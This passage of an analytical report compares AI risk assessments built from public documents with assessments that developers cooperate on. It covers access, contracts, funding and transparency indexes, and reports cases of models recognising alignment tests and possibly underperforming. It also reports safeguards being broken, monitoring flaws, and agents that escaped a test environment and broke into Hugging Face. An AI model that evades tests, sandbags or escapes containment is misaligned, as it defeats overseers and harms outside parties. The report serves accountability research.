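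METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a clearer case of this. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, which again saw non-public material, doesn't think the report adequately supports that conclusion. It says the argument shouldn't convince a reader, without claiming that the risk is high. That finding is more useful than a middling grade for the document's quality.

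Readers of these reviews have to trust the developer on some points and METR on others. METR relied on Anthropic's word for facts such as the 4% figure. In 2025, METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that it expected its conclusions to depend on, but it couldn't publish the answers. Readers can see which questions METR asked and judge its reasoning, but they can't check Anthropic's answers.

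Outside assessors have also begun to examine mitigations inside companies more directly. AISI has a team that attacks frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which ordinary customers can't reach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes from a pilot with several companies. METR wants regular outside assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI to become normal across the industry, but it acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

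### When the model recognises the test

METR's worry about Opus 4.6, that a model may behave better when it detects a test, applies to much of this work. Documents from the developer cannot rule this out. Apollo Research looked for signs of it in GPT-5.5 by counting how often the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test. OpenAI reports that this happened in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

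This complicated one of Apollo's more encouraging results, that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in its tests that didn't deliberately underperform on any task in a particular set. On one of those tasks, which gave the model a reason to score badly, it got 99.6% of the answers right. But in 52% of the samples it showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test, and it sometimes named the kind of test correctly. It may have answered honestly because it generally does, or because it had identified what Apollo was testing for.

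Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down. The resulting error could also go in either direction. If Astra suspected that it was in a simulation, it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, or held back because it expected someone to be watching. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results, but after reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, it thinks the model could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

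### The version tested and the version released

OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by pointing out that AISI had tested a version from before GPT-6.2 Astra's release. According to TRT Haber, the company said the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance, and customers must pass an extra security review to get wider access. AISI's test did leave out these measures. AISI ran it with safeguards off, so the results can't confirm that the stricter safeguards work.

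Developers also revise the documents that assessors review. METR (2026) wrote one review of the 11 February version of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and another of the 3 March version. It expected the public report to be updated to match the March version in content, though perhaps not in wording, and promised to revise its review if any differences affected its opinions. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of the February Risk Report, and recommends the original because it describes the report as METR first received it. A reader who pairs a review with a different version of the report could easily credit the developer with an argument that METR never saw, or blame the developer for one it has since corrected.

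Cooperation therefore reduces assessors' uncertainty only about what the developer showed them, and only for that version. A late checkpoint probably has much the same capabilities as the model customers get, so AISI's capability results for GPT-5.5 should still be roughly right after launch. Its safeguard results are much more likely to go out of date, because a developer can change a filter without retraining the model.

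When the released model differs from the one assessors tested, the simplest remedy is to test again. The GPT-5.5 checkpoints that SecureBio tested differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on that model and report any differences as needed.

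## Who decides what assessors may see and publish?

After AISI broke through GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, only OpenAI could give AISI a working copy of the repaired version before launch. In cooperative assessments, the developer generally decides whether an assessment happens, which models the assessors get and how long they have, and it often has a say in what they publish.

Private contracts usually determine what assessors may see and publish. Brundage and colleagues note that developers write a different contract for each assessor, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. OpenAI, however, quotes several clauses from its agreements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

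### What the contracts allow

Under the clauses that OpenAI quotes, assessors can use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. They need permission to disclose confidential information, which includes the outputs of any model that isn't public on the planned publication date, anything they discovered by using such a model, and the terms of the contract.

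Under this definition, results from a helpful-only model stay confidential even after the protected version goes on sale, because developers don't normally release the helpful-only model. The same is probably true of results from a pre-release checkpoint that differs from the final model, because the clause covers "versions and snapshots". Assessors therefore need permission to publish safeguards-off results, which are the most useful for understanding inherent risk. One of the quoted clauses ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the developer has probably replaced the model.

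OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports it has cleared, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5. These reports show that OpenAI does give permission, but they can't show what it refused or what assessors left out because they expected a refusal.

The two largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were still arguing over these terms in October 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose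 whether it had made major redactions. This rule is looser than the one in OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

Developers have some good reasons for wanting control over what assessors see and publish. According to Reuters, they worry that evaluators working inside the company could carry its secrets to a rival. They may also need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a delay for this purpose. Delaying publication is sensible for a working jailbreak but harder to justify for a finding that nobody reads the monitoring alerts.

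Deciding what assessors may see and publish is difficult because the same information is often both a commercial secret and evidence about risk. A description of how a company trains its monitor might help a competitor, but an assessor might also need it to judge whether the monitor works.

### Money and access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. But an assessor may still hope for more work, and a company that dislikes one report can hire somebody else for the next.

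Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside the company, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture has more at stake than the fee because the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

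None of this proves that Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic. The best evidence that payment can bias an assessment comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

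This is a good argument for pooled funding, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI company's monitoring.

Pooled funding wouldn't stop assessors from worrying about losing access, and there is direct evidence of this concern in AI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Reuters reports that they changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the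 report. Readers can't tell how much this concern changed it.

Time was also short. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the investigators' admission that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which have worse judgement than human researchers.

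Employees may also hesitate to talk to assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That fear would make it harder for assessors to get candid interviews, even if the fear were mistaken.

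### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the industry. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits, and for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

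Disclosing financial ties is the easiest of these. It lets a reader discount Faculty's conclusions if they seem too favorable, but it doesn't reduce Accenture's interest in the partnership. Cooling-off periods address the case of an assessor who hopes for a job at the company, and OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols for them. Companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would probably make a small evaluator more dependent on a single company.

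Standard terms are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for evaluators. In the evaluators' open letter, more than 200 researchers ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Assessors can cite these documents when they negotiate, but a developer can still refuse the terms.

Funding is perhaps the least settled question. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide. The assessed company would then not be paying its assessors, but the nonprofits' budgets would limit the work, and the company would still decide who gets access.

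A right to publish doesn't help much if the assessor can't say what is missing. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

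Participating companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report*, after METR had written a private report for each of them. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, it could comment on each redaction, which made its reviews much easier to interpret.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

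Anthropic named Faculty that month, but said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. It later said it can approve reports from new evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could have final approval over Faculty's first report.

OpenAI has published more detail. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

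| Assessor | Task | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), with a separate test of monitoring planned | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
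| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than assessment, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also study selected internal evaluations, transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. It covers computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce has editorial control over the rest. Transluce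 will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That could get problems fixed, but outsiders may never learn that the problems existed.

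Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and describes as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

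These terms are clearly better for readers than those of the summer monitoring pilot, but they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other safety researchers make the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

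The programme covers only some of OpenAI's mitigations, focusing on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, where ordinary testers can see almost nothing. METR's planned test of monitoring and Apollo's work on detection should therefore provide evidence that no score based on documentation could contain. But neither is designed to test how well OpenAI catches a customer who spreads a harmful task over several accounts.

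OpenAI also presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord with President Trump in September. It commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could comply by hiring an auditor of its choice and showing that auditor very little.

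### How the UK institute lost access

Developers can also deny governments access. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic didn't give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September 2026, although similar US bodies had access. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

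Reports of a wider loss came later that month, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from foreign partners until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either US officials had finished testing Astra first or the policy was applied less consistently than the official suggested.

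In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported restrictions concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he didn't list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The announcement therefore doesn't establish that the US policy was reversed, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* claims.

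AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is good evidence that it can again test OpenAI's models early. Neither that test nor Narayan's statement shows that AISI ever got access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

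### Rights of access in law

The European Commission has a firmer basis for access. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand their documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission can therefore obtain a developer's own account of its mitigations, and can fine the developer for false or incomplete answers.

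Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access through the developer's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

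The article doesn't mention helpful-only models or switching off filters. Its wording seems broad enough to cover both, though a developer might contest that. The right belongs to the Commission, so METR or Apollo would benefit only if the Commission appointed them. The Act's rules apply to models on the EU market, so if a company uses a model only internally, its controls are probably harder for the Commission to get access to. The Act's confidentiality rules may also keep much of the evidence from the public.

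Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so the developer no longer decides whether an assessment takes place. But a duty to have an audit doesn't by itself entitle the auditor to test anything. An auditor limited to records and interviews could check whether a company followed its own procedures, but couldn't measure what share of attacks its safeguards stop.

In the version legislators considered in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. A certifying body could refuse to certify a developer that didn't let it test mitigations. But applying would be voluntary, so the body would have bargaining power but no right of access.

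AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would set rules for their conduct and reports. The public could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. This would help keep auditors independent, because they would have more to lose if they misled readers to please a client. But the bill wouldn't entitle auditors to see any developer's mitigations, or even the developer's account of them.

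A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the attack on Hugging Face. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over records about its safeguards. The state would get those records too late to prevent the incidents, and the court could keep many of the records sealed.

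## How far apart are public and cooperative assessments?

No published study seems to have scored the same AI models for risk twice under one rubric, once from public documents and once with the developers' cooperation. Nobody can therefore say how far apart the two scores would typically be, or which would usually be higher. The closest comparison is between two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers disclose rather than how risky their models are.

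### Asking developers to fill in the gaps

For the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues relied on their own search for public information, and the average score was 37. All ten developers responded to their scores, and eight contested some of them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators and the same standard for awarding a point, but asked developers to submit a report covering each indicator. Developers could include unpublished information if they let the researchers publish it. Fourteen took part, and the average rose to 58.

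Three developers chose the same model in both editions, so for them neither the model nor the rubric changed.

| Model | 2023, from public information | 2024, from the developer's report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Meta's Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | +1 |

The average gain is 19 points, but that isn't typical of any of the three developers. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and about half of its points in 2024 came from new information. OpenAI's only change was a clarification about detecting machine-generated content. The public search had found nearly everything OpenAI was willing to publish about GPT-4, but only about a third of what AI21 Labs was willing to publish about Jurassic-2. An assessor who has only the public search can't tell how much more a developer would be willing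 to publish.

Across all 14 developers, new disclosures added 14.2 points on average, or about two thirds of the 21-point rise. Changes in which companies were included explain little of the rise, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. Newer models, documents published between the editions and information the researchers had overlooked probably explain most of the rest.

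Scores for mitigations rose only from 26% to 31%, while scores for disclosing computing power rose from 17% to 51%. Of the eight developers in both editions, only AI21 Labs improved on mitigations. Meta and OpenAI stayed at three of the five mitigation indicators. They still lacked a reproducible test and a third-party assessment, neither of which any developer had provided in 2023. Asking developers for more information therefore added little about mitigations, which matter most for residual risk.

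A confidential assessment might have added more information, because the developers' reports had to be public. Some developers told the researchers that they share much more with their customers than they can publish. Others didn't have the information and would have had to spend money to produce it. A cooperative assessor would learn something new from a developer that keeps its test results private, but could only confirm the gap at one that never ran the tests.

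The transparency index also can't show whether cooperation tends to make a risk assessment better or worse for the developer, because a new disclosure can raise a developer's score but not lower it. By contrast, an assessor who gets deeper access may discover that a filter fails, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5.

### Why the 2025 edition is harder to compare

The latest edition, published in December 2025, used both ways of gathering evidence. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports for six that didn't.

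| Edition | Who gathered the evidence | Developers | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The researchers | 10 | The original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | The developers | 14 | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | Seven developers, and the researchers for six others | 13 | 100, of which only 9 were unchanged | 41 |

The drop from 58 to 41 doesn't measure the effect of losing developers' help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 55 of its indicators were new and several of the old ones were stricter. The list of companies changed too. Comparing only the nine companies in both editions doesn't solve the problem, because they still faced different questions. Seven of the nine scored lower. Meta and IBM each wrote their own reports both times, but Meta fell from 60 to 31 while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

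Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. Mistral had also switched from an open-weight model to a closed one, so its fall is poor evidence of how the method affects scores.

The 2025 edition used the same indicators for every company. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the others averaged 25. This 29-point gap is the largest between assisted and unassisted scores in any edition, but the two averages come from different companies. Writing a report lets a company reveal things the researchers couldn't have found, but companies that agree to write one may also be more open to begin with.

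The researchers checked this with six indicators on which a company can score only by making something public, such as its model's weights or terms of use, that they could find without its help. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others averaged 3.5, so the two groups already differed in how much they made public. If the other companies had lagged by the same proportion on all 100 indicators, they would have averaged about 41. On that very rough basis, this difference explains a little under half of the 29-point gap, and the reports could explain the rest.

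The average of 54 is also much higher because of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses and scored 95, 72 and 66. The other four companies that wrote reports averaged 36.5. Anthropic didn't write a report and scored 46, higher than any of those four. However, it discussed its scores extensively with the researchers, so its 46 isn't based purely on documentation either.

All 13 companies could respond to their initial scores, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher on average. This comparison keeps the company, model and rubric the same, but it is not purely between public and cooperative assessments, because seven of the initial scores already reflected the company's own report. A small part of the increase also came from the researchers applying their standards more consistently.

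Some of what companies add in such exchanges was already public. For the six companies that hadn't written reports, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. For each company, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators on average, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on 8. An assessor could therefore improve a score based on public documents by searching more thoroughly, without any new access.

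Asking companies directly can also lead them to disclose their mitigations, at least in general terms. An earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described measures against theft, partly because the index had prompted some of them to disclose more. The two lists of companies differ, so the improvement is hard to measure.

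Companies sometimes explicitly refused requests for information. Anthropic told the researchers that information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google said that it didn't publicly disclose information for 30. Google's refusals mainly concerned training data, computing power, model design and costs. If the companies have that information and would show it to an assessor in confidence, Anthropic's score could rise from 46 to as much as 73 and Google's from 41 to as much as 71. Even then, the assessor might know little about how well the companies' mitigations work.

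### Companies that answered a safety survey

In the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, the five companies that answered the survey average 1.83 on the American grade-point scale, and the four that didn't average 0.58. The 1.25-point gap is not a measure of how much answering affected a company's score.

Part of the difference arises because answering itself earns credit in the Information Sharing domain. This effect is probably tiny. If reviewers weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, the best possible mark for answering would add about 0.07 to the overall score.

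The answers may also have helped companies in other domains by giving reviewers information about practices that weren't public. If that were the main reason for the gap, it should be largest in domains with the most survey questions and small in those with none. But when the letter grades are converted to points, respondents lead by about 1.2 points in current harms, a domain with no survey section, where reviewers relied mostly on outside benchmarks and public incidents. They lead by about 1.4 in Governance & Accountability, which includes the subject of almost half the survey questions. Rounding of the letter grades could account for the difference between these leads.

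The companies that answered the survey probably differ from the rest in ways that have little to do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish safety frameworks and had the four highest scores. Among the companies that didn't answer, only xAI has a framework.

Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, allow a closer comparison. Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't answer and scored 0.87. They got the same letter grades in five of the six domains. In Governance & Accountability, Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai an F, even though the survey asks most about that domain. Answering can hurt a company if it confirms that a policy doesn't exist. Still, a single pair can't show how either company would have scored if it had made the opposite choice.

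xAI might look like a better test because it had answered in earlier editions. When it didn't answer in 2026, it fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. A D is worth at least 1.0 and xAI now has 0.65, so its score probably fell by 0.35 or more. Losing the credit for answering would explain only about a fifth of that. With the credit restored, xAI would still be seventh, although its score of about 0.72 would just be enough for a D-.

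Missing survey answers may have contributed to some of the low grades, but other things had changed too. This edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale. They also found large gaps in xAI's testing, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. Z.ai's grade also fell, from a D to a D-, even though it answered the survey.

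### What credit ratings add

Credit rating agencies produce both kinds of assessment. A borrower requests a solicited rating, usually pays for it, and gives the agency non-public information. An agency issues an unsolicited rating on its own initiative, relying mainly on public information.

Winnie Poon's 2003 paper *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Biased Downward?* examined Standard & Poor's ratings of 265 firms in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. Unsolicited ratings were lower than solicited ones, even after she accounted for the firms' finances and their countries' credit risk. Firms that hadn't asked for a rating were also financially weaker, but this self-selection didn't fully explain the difference.

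Agencies that lack information may be cautious and rate a borrower lower than they would if they knew more. They may also have commercial reasons to be harsh on firms that don't pay or generous to those that do. *Rating Opaque Borrowers*, a 2010 paper by Christina Bannier, Patrick Behr and André Güttler, used defaults by borrowers outside the United States between 1996 and 2006 to study the causes. If unsolicited ratings are too low, borrowers with those ratings should default less often than borrowers with the same solicited rating. If the gap exists only because weaker borrowers don't ask to be rated, the default rates should be about the same. The paper concluded that agencies' caution could explain part of the gap.

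Default rates can't show an agency's motive, however. Borrowers with unsolicited ratings would default less often than others with the same rating whether the agency was cautious about missing information, punishing firms that hadn't paid, or flattering those that had. Borrowers who solicit ratings provide both private information and a fee, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

The same problem arises when an AI developer both pays an assessor and controls its access. Transluce is a partial exception because OpenAI gives it access and covers its computing costs but does not otherwise pay it. Comparing several such assessments with paid ones that had similar access would help separate the effect of information from the effect of payment.

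The credit-rating gap is not a reliable guide to the size or direction of the gap in AI risk scores. When a borrower cooperates, agencies usually learn more by reading its documents and talking to its managers. This is closer to METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports than to tests that attack a product or run a model with its safeguards off. Those tests can uncover problems that the developer didn't know about, so cooperation may lower an AI company's score more often than it would lower a borrower's rating.

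Researchers can also check credit ratings against many defaults, but there are few severe AI incidents to compare with risk scores, and companies don't always report them. Credit ratings are good evidence that participation and scores can be correlated for several reasons, but researchers therefore can't use them to correct AI scores based on documentation.

### Did the scores anticipate later events?

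The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so later tests and incidents offer a limited check on it. In one such test, in July, FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks and found none for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, many for Google's, and even more for xAI's, at lower cost.

The index ranks these companies in a matching order, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI last. The match is mildly encouraging but could easily be luck, since a random ranking of the four would put Google DeepMind third and xAI fourth one time in twelve.

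The index was much less informative about the size of the differences. OpenAI's overall score is only 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind's, but its model cost at least fifty times as much to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's score is 1.36 higher than xAI's, but its model cost only about five times as much. The index covers many things besides jailbreaks, so nobody should expect the figures to match closely. But a reader who used the overall scores to judge how hard each product was to misuse would have thought Google DeepMind's lead over xAI was larger than OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind, when it was smaller.

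The other event involved containment, a different kind of mitigation. During a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The index had just ranked OpenAI first for Risk Assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers. OpenAI's letter grade was a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's.

The six indicators in that domain cover testing for dangerous capabilities, methods of drawing those capabilities out, trials with human users, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. None covers the failure, so a company could do well on all six and still run its tests in an environment that a capable model could escape.

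Two indicators in other domains come closer. Risk Treatment covers containment, but it assesses commitments in the company's safety framework. Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, part of the Existential Safety domain, covers whether the company has technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when it uses models internally. Reviewers gave OpenAI a D+ in that domain, which is not especially reassuring, but Anthropic also got a D+ and every other company scored lower. The grade therefore couldn't have identified OpenAI as the company most likely to have this accident.

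The index did cover a related weakness. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended that it evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. An evaluation is a kind of internal use, so the recommendation was relevant, but it concerned the timing of tests, and following it wouldn't have made the test environment more secure.

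The published cooperative assessments had not covered the failed containment either. The UK institute tested GPT-5.5 in a simulated corporate network and found useful evidence that an escaped agent could do damage, which a score based only on policies wouldn't have provided. But the simulation was the institute's own, so the tests couldn't show whether OpenAI's test environment would contain an agent.

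METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered internal use of AI at several companies, which was closer to the problem, but it came from a limited pilot. METR and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring only after the attack.

Deeper access would have helped only if an assessor had used it to examine the test environment, for example, by reviewing its network connections, trying to escape it, and checking how quickly staff noticed. Outside experts can also have trouble containing agents, as the UK institute did in its own cyber evaluation with live internet access.

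The attack doesn't prove that OpenAI deserved a lower grade for Risk Assessment than its competitors. A company that runs more cyber tests, and tries harder to bring out its models' full abilities, creates more opportunities for an agent to escape. The index rightly rewards that testing, because a company that never does it may know much less about what it is releasing. The domain needs a separate indicator for how safely a company runs its tests, since otherwise a higher grade may come with a greater chance of an accident during testing.

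The index's next edition can count the attack under its indicator for major incidents. That would make the score reflect OpenAI's record more accurately, but it wouldn't show that the index could have predicted the attack.

### A study that would settle the comparison

A proper comparison would start with one version of each model and one copy of the public record, both fixed on the same day. Assessors would use a rubric to score the model's capability, the effectiveness of each mitigation, and the developer's practices separately. They would give a best estimate and a range for each, so the study could measure changes in their uncertainty as well as in the scores.

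The organisers would randomly divide the assessors for each developer into two teams. Both would begin by scoring the public record. One team would then question the developer, read confidential documents, and test the model with its safeguards on and off, revising its scores after each step. The other would spend the same number of extra hours on public documents. Without this second team, the organisers could easily credit private access with improvements that came from a more thorough search. The use of an AI agent in the 2025 transparency index showed that this could happen.

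Assessors who read the same documents also disagree. In the 2024 transparency index, two researchers scoring independently gave different marks in about 15% of cases, even though each mark was either a point or no point. Judgements about risk leave more room for disagreement. The study would therefore need several assessors on each team, so that it could compare the gap between the teams with the disagreement within them.

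Developers that volunteer may differ from those that refuse, as they seem to in the safety survey, so the organisers should invite every developer in an existing index and publish who declined. A regulator with legal powers of access could choose the developers itself, although confidentiality rules might limit what it could publish. Participants should agree beforehand to release both sets of scores, even those a developer dislikes. The evidence behind a score could stay confidential, and the score alone would give an attacker little help.

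The study would also need more developers than most indexes cover. The three models scored twice in the transparency index gained 50, 6 and 1 points. If gains in the new study also averaged 19 points and varied as much, the study would need about 18 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting the average gain at the usual level of statistical significance, and the AI Safety Index covers only nine. A smaller study could still show which mitigations public documents describe worst, even if its estimate of the overall gap was imprecise.

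Even a large gap between the two teams' scores wouldn't show which team was right. Both teams should also make predictions that a third group can test, such as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, the time before the developer suspends an attacker's account, and the chance that an agent escapes from a test environment. The third group, which wouldn't have seen either team's scores, would run the tests with the developer's permission, using a simulation whenever a failure could harm outsiders. If the team with access predicted the results no better than the team with public documents, the access added little, however different their scores were.

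Assessors who already have access agreements could run a much cheaper version. Before opening any confidential file, they would score the company from public documents and give the score to someone else to hold. They would score the company again at the end and publish both scores. This version would have no second team to show the effect of extra time, and the companies would still be volunteers, but each assessment would provide a direct before-and-after comparison.

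## How should a score from public documents be reported?

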